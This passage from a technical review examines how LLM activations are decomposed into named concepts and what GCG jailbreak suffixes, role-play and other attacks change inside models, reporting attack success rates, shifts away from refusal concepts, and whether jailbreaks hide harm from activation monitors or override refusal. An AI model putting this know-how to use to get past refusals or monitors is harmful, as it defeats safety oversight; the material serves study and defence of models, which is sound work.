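PaCE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more vectors than dimensions. Overcomplete dictionaries always allow this kind of exchange. Feature Stories' dictionary is small enough that least squares could have a single solution, but near-duplicates would make that solution sensitive to small changes in h. If the dictionary held only deception and pretence, changing the second number of h by 0.1 would change deception's weight by 0.29, compared with 0.13 if it held only fiction and deception.

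To choose among the exact solutions, researchers require the weights to be sparse, meaning that most are zero. This assumes that a text expresses only a few of the concepts in the dictionary and that the model builds its activation from those few. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, list conditions that guarantee a sparse decomposition exists. Inputs must contain few concepts, and the network must represent those concepts linearly and ignore incidental details such as camera angle or choice of synonym. The researchers don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. The conditions seem more plausible for a photograph of a dog on a beach than for the last token of a long role-play prompt, where the activation may reflect a persona, a plot, a set of rules and a request.

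There may be more than one sparse set of weights. In the example, three different pairs of concepts reconstruct h exactly, so looking for the fewest concepts doesn't give a single answer. Sparse weights are easier to recover in spaces with more dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the standard result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With N concepts of which at most K are active, recovery is likely to succeed when the number of dimensions exceeds roughly K log(N/K), up to a constant. For 200 active concepts out of PaCE's 10,000, K log(N/K) is about 780, far below the 5,120 dimensions of its larger model.

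That result also requires any small group of vectors in the dictionary to be close to perpendicular, which probably isn't true of concept dictionaries. Random vectors usually meet this condition, but vectors for near-duplicate concepts such as warmth and empathy don't. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee correct weights for the related concepts that matter most to distinguish when studying jailbreaks.

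### The elastic net

Trying every small subset of 10,000 concepts would take far too long. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes two classical shortcuts: greedy methods that add concepts one at a time, and methods that penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead of counting the non-zero ones. PaCE uses a version of the second, called the elastic net:

minimise ½‖h − Dw‖² + α(τ‖w‖₁ + (1 − τ)·½‖w‖²)

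As in SAE training, the first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The new term, ‖w‖², is the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights and tends to spread weight over similar concepts. Luo and colleagues set α, the overall strength of the penalty, to 0.05 and τ, the balance between its two parts, to 0.95, so the penalty consists mostly of the absolute weights.

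In the example, the absolute weights of the original answer add up to 3. With 1.53 fiction and 1.33 pretence, the total is 2.87, the smallest of any exact solution. A penalty on absolute weights is therefore lower for the explanation without deception. Pretence points in nearly the same direction as h, so using it allows smaller weights. Minimising the sum of squared weights among exact solutions would instead give a mix of all three concepts, with 1.70 fiction, 0.35 deception and 0.86 pretence.

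PaCE's actual settings give 1.50 fiction, 1.31 pretence and no deception. The weights are slightly smaller than in the exact solution because the penalty favours smaller weights, even if they leave a little of h unexplained. This is the best solution to the problem as stated, even though it omits one of the two concepts that produced the activation.

Luo and colleagues tested values of τ by removing harmful concepts from activations and rating the safety of the model's answers with a benchmark's scorer. The score was 68.9% with squares alone (τ = 0), 65.4% at 0.35, 71.6% at 0.65, 72.0% at 0.95 and 66.5% with absolute weights alone (τ = 1). The scores don't rise or fall steadily with τ, so differences of a few points may be noise. Squares alone, which generally give every concept some weight, scored higher than absolute weights alone. The safety score is useful for choosing an editing method,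 but it is weak evidence of which decomposition is correct.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit is the best-known greedy method. It repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the current remainder with every concept vector, and add the concept with the largest absolute value.
2. Refit the weights of all the concepts chosen so far by least squares.
3. Subtract the result from h to get a new remainder.

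The method stops once it has chosen a set number of concepts or the remainder is small enough. In the example, the first scores are 2.6 for fiction, 2.2 for deception and 2.56 for pretence, so the method starts with fiction. Subtracting 2.6v₁ leaves (0, 0.8), on which deception scores 0.64 and pretence 0.48. The method adds deception and refits both weights, which gives the correct values of 2 for fiction and 1 for deception. Without the refit, the weight for fiction would remain 2.6.

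| Rule | Fiction | Deception | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that produced h | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Projection readout | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.56 |
| Exact fit, smallest sum of squares | 1.70 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Exact fit, smallest sum of absolute weights | 1.53 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Elastic net with PaCE's settings | 1.50 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Matching pursuit got the right answer here by luck, because fiction outscored pretence by only 0.04 in the first round. Suppose the activation had contained slightly more deception, h = 2v₁ + 1.2v₂ = (2.72, 0.96). Pretence would then score 2.75 and fiction 2.72, so the method would choose pretence first and fiction second. The result would be 1.44 fiction, 1.6 pretence and no deception, even though the activation contained more deception than before. The method never drops a concept it has chosen, so a mistake in the first round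 stays in the result.

In 2024 Luo and colleagues compared the two solvers within PaCE, using the same safety score. The elastic net took 0.411 seconds per decomposition and scored 72.0%. Matching pursuit limited to 50 concepts took 0.045 seconds and scored 63.1%. With 150 concepts it took about as long as the elastic net, at 0.381 seconds, and scored 66.9%. With 200 concepts it took 0.749 seconds and scored 70.8%. Matching pursuit is therefore faster only when it uses few concepts.

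The comparison favours long lists, which are hard to read. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Even the shortest list in the PaCE test is longer than that. A reader would have to ignore many of the smaller weights that were needed for the solver's fit.

### Ruling out negative weights

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, decomposes the output of CLIP's image encoder rather than a chat model's activations. Its design deals with a question that any list of concepts raises, which is what a negative weight means. The researchers allow only weights of zero or more:

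minimise ‖Dw − h‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight ≥ 0

Apart from that restriction, this is the elastic net with τ = 1 and λ in place of α. The method typically uses 5 to 20 concepts per image.

The researchers don't allow negative weights because most concepts have no opposite, so it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would be, and even opposites such as "day" and "night" aren't negatives of each other in CLIP. When they allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the chosen concepts matched people's captions less well, because they often included things that weren't in the picture.

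The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because it depends on the dictionary. In Feature Stories, a negative weight has a clear meaning because each vector runs from an antagonist to a concept. PaCE also allows negative weights, but its vectors are principal directions, whose sign is ambiguous, as Luo and colleagues note. A negative weight for "violence" could mean less violence than usual or that the vector points the wrong way.

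In the example, the restriction rules out the solution with −3.29 deception but still allows every mixture of the other two solutions. SpLiCE reduces this kind of ambiguity by pruning its dictionary before it calculates any weights. The dictionary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions, and no two vectors may have a cosine above 0.9. Deception and pretence have a cosine of 0.96, so pruning would remove at least one of them.

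In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) apply a stricter filter to image embeddings. They add concepts one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the reconstruction error, and reject any that is a combination of those already chosen. Least squares on the resulting dictionary has only one solution, but that solution depends on which concepts the filter keeps. The weights are 2 and 1 if it keeps fiction and deception, and 1.53 and 1.33 if it keeps fiction and pretence.

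### One pass through an encoder

The elastic net, matching pursuit and SpLiCE solve a new problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead calculates all the weights in a single pass, using an encoder it learned during training. This makes SAEs practical for large collections of prompts. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, uses them to analyse harmful prompts in several languages. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding. The difference between the encoder's weights and the best sparse weights for the same dictionary is called the amortisation gap.

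Before ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each SAE weight is a projection readout along a direction the encoder has learned, plus an offset. The calculation doesn't compare how well other concepts explain the activation. In the example, pretence equals 0.35 fiction plus 0.75 deception. Without the offsets, any readout that is positive for pretence is also positive for fiction, deception or both, so the pretence entry will sometimes be active when there is no pretence. A negative offset can act as a threshold, but the entry will then miss weak pretence and still respond to one of the other concepts if it is strong enough.

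O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more concepts can be active at once, an encoder of this form will get the weights wrong for some sparse mixtures, even with a perfect dictionary and when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible.

They also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts at a time. Given the true dictionary, a larger neural network recovered the weights nearly 10% better than an SAE encoder, measured by correlation with the true weights. Starting from the SAE's weights and optimising them for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%.

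The advantage of sparse coding didn't carry over to a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, had one language model label a sample of the entries, and tested whether another could use the labels to predict where each entry was active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, compared with 0.83 for the larger encoder. They say they had not optimised their sparse coding for data at this scale, so the test doesn't settle whether more exact weights are easier to interpret. It does suggest a more complex encoder doesn't necessarily make the entries harder to label.

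Researchers can also check a surprising result without retraining the SAE, by keeping its dictionary and replacing its encoder with a solver. For example, if the encoder gives "deception" a weight of zero on a jailbreak, they can run matching pursuit on the same dictionary and see whether the weight is still zero.

### What the remainder contains

Sparse methods usually leave part of the activation unexplained. In other uses of sparse coding, people discard this remainder as noise, but PaCE keeps it in case it holds something the model needs, such as grammar.

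Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the remainder in SpLiCE mostly held information unrelated to the meaning of the image. SpLiCE's reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings, by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from a dictionary of random vectors, yet images could be classified from them almost as accurately as from the originals. But some of the remainder was meaningful. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, includes many animals that one or two common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary improved accuracy considerably.

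Gong and colleagues discard the remainder so that every classification depends only on named concepts. Across 11 image datasets, accuracy without task-specific training averaged 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for the original embeddings. Little useful information was lost because they had selected concepts that together cover the space of embeddings. For a chat model with a dictionary chosen by hand, the remainder could contain the concept that made the jailbreak work.

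A remainder can contain concepts that are in the dictionary. With PaCE's settings, the remainder in the example is about (0.05, 0.02), which points in almost exactly the same direction as h. It is the part of the activation that the weights miss because the penalty shrank them. If someone deleted both concepts and put the remainder back, a small amount of the original mixture would remain.

A small remainder also doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. Suppose someone wants to delete deception from h. Matching pursuit gives deception a weight of 1, so the edit turns h into (2, 0) and leaves only fiction. The elastic net gives deception a weight of 0, so the same edit does nothing, and all of the deception stays in h as part of the pretence component.

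## What do gibberish suffixes look like in concept space?

A GCG suffix is a harder test for concept vectors than a role-play prompt, because nobody can check the result against the wording. Scherbakov and colleagues tested suffixes with Feature Stories, their dictionary of 1,036 contrasting pairs. They used projection readouts, which give each concept a separate score rather than finding a weighted sum of concepts that reconstructs the activation. By these scores, the suffixes moved three chat models away from concepts such as refusing to help with bioweapons. That fits the suffixes' purpose as jailbreaks, but the scores may contain much less detail than the long list of concept names suggests.

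### The Feature Stories experiment

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two standard test sets. They used a faster version of GCG to find a suffix for every request on each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the requests with and without the suffixes. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a successful attack.

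| Model | AdvBench, no suffix | AdvBench, with suffix | JailbreakBench, no suffix | JailbreakBench, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5% | 56.9% | 5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 38.1% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 0% | 12% |

To see what the suffixes changed, Scherbakov and colleagues recorded the activation at the last input token, after the chat template and before the model had written anything. They averaged these activations over all the requests in a test set, once without suffixes and once with them. They then compared both averages with every concept vector v:

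Δc = cos(h̄_plain, v) − cos(h̄_suffix, v)

Here h̄_plain and h̄_suffix are the two averages. A positive Δc means the suffixes moved the average away from the named concept and towards its antagonist. For example, if the cosine with "refusing bioweapon assistance" fell from 0.25 to 0.06, Δc would be 0.19. The researchers calculated Δc at every layer, kept the largest absolute value for each concept, and ranked all 1,036 concepts by that value.

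Averaging before taking the cosine cancels much of what differs between requests, such as their topics, so a small but consistent change is easier to see. However, the cosine of an average can differ greatly from the average cosine. Suppose two requests have the activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each has a cosine of 0.32 with the concept vector (1, 0), but their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1. A shift of 0.2 in the cosine of the group average therefore doesn't mean a typical request shifted by 0.2. The researchers plot individual requests for the four largest shifts in each model, but their rankings use only the averages.

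### The largest shifts

These are some of the ten largest shifts for each model on AdvBench:

| Model | Rank | Concept → antagonist | Layer | Δc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | refusing to generate child sexual abuse material → generating it | 28 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | resisting hypothetical framing → complying with it | 29 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | rejecting ciphered harmful requests → fulfilling them | 28 | 0.193 |
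| Qwen3-8B | 10 | resetting an unsafe conversation → continuing it | 28 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | robustness to preference-model gaming → preference-model gaming | 24 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | inclusive design → exclusive design | 24 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | resisting mass harm → assisting in human extinction | 24 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | guilt → innocence | 24 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | refusing to disclose secrets in role-play → disclosing them | 30 | 0.153 |
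| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | refusing bioweapon assistance → providing it | 34 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | resisting gradual escalation → yielding to it | 32 | 0.145 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | resisting mass harm → assisting in human extinction | 34 | 0.140 |

Shifts of this size are unlikely to be random noise. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of less than 0.02 with any given vector.

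Three models and two test sets give six top-ten lists. Scherbakov and colleagues note that five safety concepts each appear in four of them. These are resistance to hypothetical framing, refusal to help with bioweapons, refusal to disclose secrets in role-play, resistance to mass harm, and "plain-text policy application", whose antagonist is complying with encoded requests.

The four out of six mostly reflects agreement between the two test sets rather than between models. Qwen's two lists contain the same ten concepts, Gemma's share eight and Llama's share six. Only one concept, plain-text policy application, appears for all three models. On AdvBench, Qwen and Gemma share three concepts, far more than expected by chance, while Qwen and Llama share none.

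Llama's lists are also harder to interpret. The top entry is about gaming a preference model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Further down are inclusive design, universal access and the removal of barriers, which have no obvious connection to a string of gibberish after a harmful request. On JailbreakBench, the fourth-largest shift is from verbosity to terseness. In one example, the researchers steered Llama towards terseness at a different layer and it answered "I can't help with that", the opposite of what a jailbreak achieves.

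### Ten names, perhaps one direction

Qwen's lists look the most coherent. All ten concepts describe some way of refusing or resisting, and all ten antagonists describe complying. The shifts on AdvBench lie between 0.165 and 0.202, with nine at layer 28 and one at layer 29. We would expect this if the suffixes changed a single comply-or-refuse direction that all ten vectors share.

Scherbakov and colleagues single out the entry on ciphered requests as a sign that their dictionary can find interpretable structure in opaque text. But the character who rejects the request and the one who fulfils it are both dealing with a cipher, so subtracting one set of stories from the other mostly cancels the cipher. The entry is therefore weak evidence that Qwen mistakes the gibberish for a coded message.

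The researchers' own measurements support this point. For each pair of stories, they compared the concept vector with a direction representing the situation the two stories share. In Qwen3-8B, the two were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with an average cosine of 0.00. A large shift on the cipher vector is therefore poor evidence that the model represents a cipher, and the bioweapon entry likewise doesn't show that it represents bioweapons.

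A single direction could explain all ten shifts if the concept vectors were similar enough. If the suffixes caused a change only along that direction, each concept's shift would be roughly proportional to its cosine with it. If the top concept pointed exactly along the direction, the tenth would need a cosine of 0.165/0.202, or about 0.82. Some vectors in Feature Stories are this close together, including those for warmth and empathy. The cosines among Qwen's ten vectors would show whether they are too.

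A single direction is a less convincing explanation for Llama, whose list includes moves from guilt to innocence, towards gaming and towards sycophancy. This mix could reflect several changes at once, or it could reflect the few directions shared across the whole dictionary. By one measure of how evenly the variation is spread, Qwen's 1,036 vectors behave like a set with only about ten independent directions.

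The arrows in the rankings can also mislead. A cosine falling from 0.30 to 0.10 and one falling from 0.10 to −0.10 both give a Δc of 0.20, but only the second becomes negative and ends up on the antagonist's side. A harmful request without a suffix presumably starts with high scores on concepts related to refusal, because the model is about to refuse. Anything that replaced much of that activation would lower those scores, even if it added nothing related to compliance. "Less like refusing bioweapon assistance" is therefore a safer description than "more like providing it".

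Choosing the layer separately for each concept also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because it means comparing shifts from different layers as if they described one state of the model. Llama's shift towards terseness, for example, peaks at layer 32, the last one, while most of its other large shifts peak at layer 24.

### Similar shifts, different success rates

Gemma's largest shift on AdvBench is 0.153, almost the same as Llama's 0.152. But the suffixes succeeded on only 9.8% of requests for Gemma, compared with 38.1% for Llama. If these shifts were enough to cause compliance, we would expect more successful attacks on Gemma.

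The rankings pool successful and failed attacks, so Gemma's average comes from about 51 successes and 469 failures. If the failed attacks had changed nothing, the successful ones would have needed an implausibly large average shift of roughly 1.6, on a scale where the largest possible change is 2. This calculation is rough because the researchers averaged activations rather than cosines, but it suggests that many suffixes moved Gemma away from the refusal concepts without producing a harmful answer.

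Comparisons of shift size are less reliable across models than within one model. The shifts are differences between raw cosines, and activations often contain a large component that is the same for every prompt but differs in size between models.

Suppose a suffix reduces the amount of a concept from 3 to 1, and the shared component is perpendicular to the concept and has length 10. The cosine falls from 0.29 to 0.10, a shift of 0.19. If the shared component has length 20, the same reduction shifts the cosine by only 0.10. Gemma's and Llama's nearly equal shifts could therefore correspond to quite different changes in the concept. Separate rankings for Gemma's successful and failed attacks would avoid this problem.

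*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) did relate shifts to success within each model, but only for the refusal direction. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on requests they had not been optimised for.

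For every combination, they measured the "suffix push", which has the same form and sign as Δc but uses dot products instead of cosines. They also measured the orthogonal shift, the length of the part of the change perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suffixes that worked on other requests mainly pushed strongly away from refusal. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its effect varied between models.

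This supports the view that a single direction accounts for much of what a successful suffix does. A larger dictionary could help explain the orthogonal shift, whose size is known but whose meaning is not. The most informative concepts would be those that still change after the refusal direction is removed from their vectors. Ranking concepts by their raw shifts mixes these with concepts that only overlap with refusal.

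Ball and colleagues also found that requests were easier to jailbreak when their activations pointed less towards refusal. The low jailbreak success rate on Gemma would make sense if its activations started further along the refusal direction, so that the same shift still left them on the refusing side. Of the models, Gemma complied least often without a suffix, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

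Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix was more likely to work on a request similar in meaning to the one it was optimised for. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. The suffixes therefore seem to act on something that very different harmful requests have in common, which is another reason not to read topics such as bioweapons into the Feature Stories profile.

### Would any suffix do this?

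Feature Stories compares requests with an optimised suffix to requests with no suffix. It doesn't test random or harmless suffixes, so some of the measured change could come from adding any unusual text between the request and the chat template.

Arditi and colleagues included this control when they used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length for each instruction. The cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was very high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

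The refusal-related shifts in Feature Stories are therefore unlikely to come only from the extra tokens. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix, on one small model and along one direction, so their result doesn't show whether random text would also move Llama towards terseness or exclusive design. Running random suffixes through the Feature Stories vectors could easily test this without any optimisation.

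Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, compared whole activations instead of a single direction. They correlated the model's last hidden state for a harmful prompt plus a suffix with its last hidden states for the prompt alone and the suffix alone. In their example, adding a meaningless suffix of 20 exclamation marks barely changed the prompt's state. The state for the combined prompt had a correlation of 0.99 with the prompt's state and 0.01 with the suffix's. With GCG suffixes, the correlations were 0.57 with the prompt's state and 0.73 with the suffix's.

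GCG suffixes evidently change much more than a single score. This makes it harder to tell whether a positive Δc means that the suffix specifically suppresses refusal or that it replaces most of the activation, including the part related to refusal. Twenty exclamation marks are a weak control for this because a repeated common token is much less unusual than a string of unrelated word fragments.

### Suffixes that carry an answering style

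One way to learn what a suffix represents is to add it to harmless requests and look at the answers. If the answers change consistently, the suffix has an effect that doesn't depend on a harmful topic. The Feature Stories experiment adds suffixes only to harmful requests, so it can't separate such effects from the model's reaction to the harmful request itself.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to suffixes they had optimised to produce harmful answers. Some of these suffixes also changed the answers to harmless requests in recognisable ways. One made models answer in the style of a program in BASIC, an old programming language, so that a request for health tips produced numbered lines with PRINT commands. Another made the answers repetitive. These styles appeared in roughly 54–63% of answers to harmless requests, depending on the suffix and on whether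 GPT-4 or a person judged them. Both suffixes also succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests.

The researchers also optimised suffixes only to produce a particular style on harmless data. On Llama 2 7B, a text suffix for point-by-point answers worked as a jailbreak on 67.8% of harmful requests. A suffix for poetry produced its style just as reliably on harmless requests, in about 88% of answers, but never jailbroke this model, so a strong style alone is not enough for a jailbreak. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, the poetry suffix worked as a jailbreak 66.8% of the time.

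Zhao and colleagues suggest that such features can dominate the model's response and override its safety training. If so, a fixed dictionary could accurately describe a suffix's effect but miss its cause. For example, if a suffix worked by making the model write in the style of a BASIC program, the best description would be "BASIC program", but a dictionary of safety concepts would mostly register the resulting loss of refusal.

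It is unclear how many suffixes work this way. Zhao and colleagues saw no recognisable effect from some of their suffixes, either because there was none or because they missed it. For the BASIC and repetition examples, they also fed vectors directly into the model, which gives an optimiser more freedom than choosing real tokens does. They found some text suffixes with distinct styles, but each suffix had to work across many requests, which may favour a general style, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request.

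### What optimisation does to ordinary prompts

Some of a suffix's distinctive features may have nothing to do with safety. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG for a mostly harmless purpose, which was to find strings that made a model produce continuations similar to those it gave for ordinary prompts. They used 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories.

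The resulting strings look like gibberish but often contain recognisable fragments. One optimised version of a prompt asking for the web address of a book recommendation site included "books" and "URL". The researchers removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A single token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was most often punctuation, although nouns were the most common type of token overall. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern, so it doesn't explain what is special about optimised ones.

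In the two models whose training text the researchers could examine, the optimised prompts used tokens that were rarer in that text than those in the original prompts. This may be because models have had less training on rare tokens, so these tokens might give the search a stronger signal.

Optimised prompts are also represented differently inside the model from ordinary ones, even when their effect is nearly the same. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few values from the last token's activation that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy. In chat models, the predictions the researchers read from each layer were similar for the optimised and ordinary versions of a prompt in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few.

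This makes the Feature Stories shifts harder to interpret. Most of the largest ones occur about three-quarters of the way through the model, at layer 28 of 36 in Qwen and layer 24 of 32 in Llama. Some of the change there could be a general effect of optimised text, and could disappear before the model produces its answer. A random suffix wouldn't fully control for this, because random text hasn't been optimised. A better comparison would be a suffix that GCG had optimised for some harmless output.

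A classifier may also detect a difference that plays no part in how the prompt works. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive values to zero, the predictions changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for optimised ones at most layers. These values seem to matter to both kinds of prompt, with no clear sign that optimised prompts depended on them more.

### A weighted sum for a learned prompt

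None of these experiments reconstructs an optimised input as a weighted combination of named concepts. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) does this for harmless prompts in CLIP. It studies prompt learning, in which training replaces the words of a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" with vectors that make image classification more accurate. Like a gibberish suffix, the resulting prompt works but has no readable wording. Researchers have also written embeddings that attack image generators as weighted sums of ordinary word embeddings.

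Kamiya and colleagues applied SpLiCE, the sparse method that allows no negative weights, to the text embedding of each prompt before and after learning. Their dictionary contained the 10,000 most frequent words from a large set of image captions. They first subtracted the average word embedding from every embedding, because CLIP's text embeddings share a large component that would otherwise dominate the fit. Feature Stories does not make this correction to the activations in its suffix experiment.

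Across 11 image datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after learning, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. The largest change was for a set of satellite images, where learning improved accuracy by 60.3 percentage points. Despite this gain, the top ten words for the category "annual crop land" became less relevant, losing "farmland" and "crops" and gaining "defend" and "baseman".

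The decompositions of the learned prompts had an average cosine of 0.98 with the original embeddings, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain these odd words. However, each decomposition used about 450 words, and Kamiya and colleagues did not measure how well the top ten represent the prompt by themselves. They also warn that similar words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the turnover may come from the method rather than the learning. For the satellite images, the dictionary may have lacked suitable words.

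A weighted decomposition of a GCG suffix could easily have the same problems, since optimisation can push a prompt into regions that few ordinary words describe. If "baseman" can appear in the description of a better prompt for farmland, a strange word in the description of a jailbreak isn't good evidence of a hidden meaning. The evidence would be more convincing if the same concept reappeared with a different dictionary and solver, and was absent from suffixes that GCG optimised for harmless outputs.

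## Do jailbreaks hide the harm or override the refusal?

A jailbreak that lowers a model's refusal score could hide the harm, so that the model no longer represents the request as harmful and therefore doesn't refuse. Or it could override the refusal, so that the model still represents the harm but complies anyway. Feature Stories reports shifts caused by GCG suffixes that fit both explanations, because most of the concepts that moved contrast refusing a harmful request with fulfilling it. The difference matters for defence because a monitor that checks the activations for harm could catch a jailbreak that only overrides the refusal, but would miss one that hides the harm.

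Several groups have tried to answer this by decomposing activations into a few directions, usually one for harm and one for refusal or compliance. The best evidence suggests that optimised suffixes mostly override the refusal, while some persuasive rewordings hide the harm. But the groups disagree about what their directions represent, and the study that covered the most attack methods found little in common among them.

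### One vector for each type of jailbreak

The main evidence for hidden harm comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which first appeared in 2024 and came out in its final form in 2026. The researchers collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions, and tested seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked on a model, they ran 282 questions with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference:

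v = average of [h(question with jailbreak) − h(question alone)]

They took the activations h from a middle layer, at the end of the instruction.

In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers also built a vector for happiness and one for translating the question into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so the similarity isn't something any two vectors in these models would have.

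The researchers then tested whether a vector from one type of jailbreak could stop the others. They took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. Subtracting any of the vectors reduced the average success rate in the four models from 100% to below 14%, while subtracting random vectors of the same length left it at 57–71%. Even the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes reduced the rate to zero in the three models where they could build one. The researchers suggest that very different jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

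This transfer has a simpler explanation. Each vector is a jailbroken activation minus the activation for a plain harmful question, which the model refuses, so subtracting the vector restores some of whatever makes the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so restoring enough refusal should stop a jailbreak however it works. The transfer shows that these attacks all reduce refusal, but they could do so in different ways.

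To find out what the vectors share, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in similar words, and made a harmfulness vector from the average difference. Successful jailbreaks pointed less towards this vector than plain harmful questions did in most of the models. The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering test. These are the average success rates for the four models and for Llama 2 13B, which is harder to jailbreak:

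| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

In the Vicuna and Llama models, the vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. In Qwen they lost about half, and in MPT almost none. A weaker harmfulness signal therefore seems to explain much of the steering effect in most of these models.

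Two other results fit this explanation less well. Removing the harmfulness direction barely reduced the cosines between the jailbreak vectors, so most of their similarity comes from something else. The drop in harmfulness also didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. Prompts that asked for a poem caused some of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of questions for Vicuna 13B. A persona called "evil confidant" caused a much smaller drop in Qwen and succeeded on more than 96% of questions. The researchers conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one.

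### A toxic concept and a jailbreak concept

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that models still recognise the harm in a jailbreak, but that a second concept overrides this recognition. They ran nine attacks on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their "toxic concept" is whatever distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones, and their "jailbreak concept" is whatever distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts.

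To extract the toxic concept, they pair harmful prompts with benign ones at random, subtract the last-token activations within each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a table D. The concept vector is the first singular vector of D, the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Dv‖². They then multiply v by the model's output matrix, which normally turns an activation into a score for each possible next token, and list the tokens with the highest scores. Pairing jailbreaks with benign prompts instead gives a toxic concept for each attack, and pairing jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts gives the jailbreak concept.

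This method can give a different vector from a difference in means. Suppose the differences for two pairs are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which is what the pairs have in common. But the first singular vector is (0, 1), because the squares of the second coordinates add up to 8 and the squares of the first add up to only 2. Random pairs differ in topic and length as well as in harm, so the largest differences may not be about harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ in a single concept, but argue from their detection results that random pairs are good enough.

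These are some of the top tokens at layer 24 of Mistral 7B:

| Prompts | Toxic concept | Jailbreak concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | |
| GCG suffixes | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure, Subject |
| AutoDAN (role-play) | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
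| Base64 (encoded text) | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| Puzzler (indirect clues) | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |

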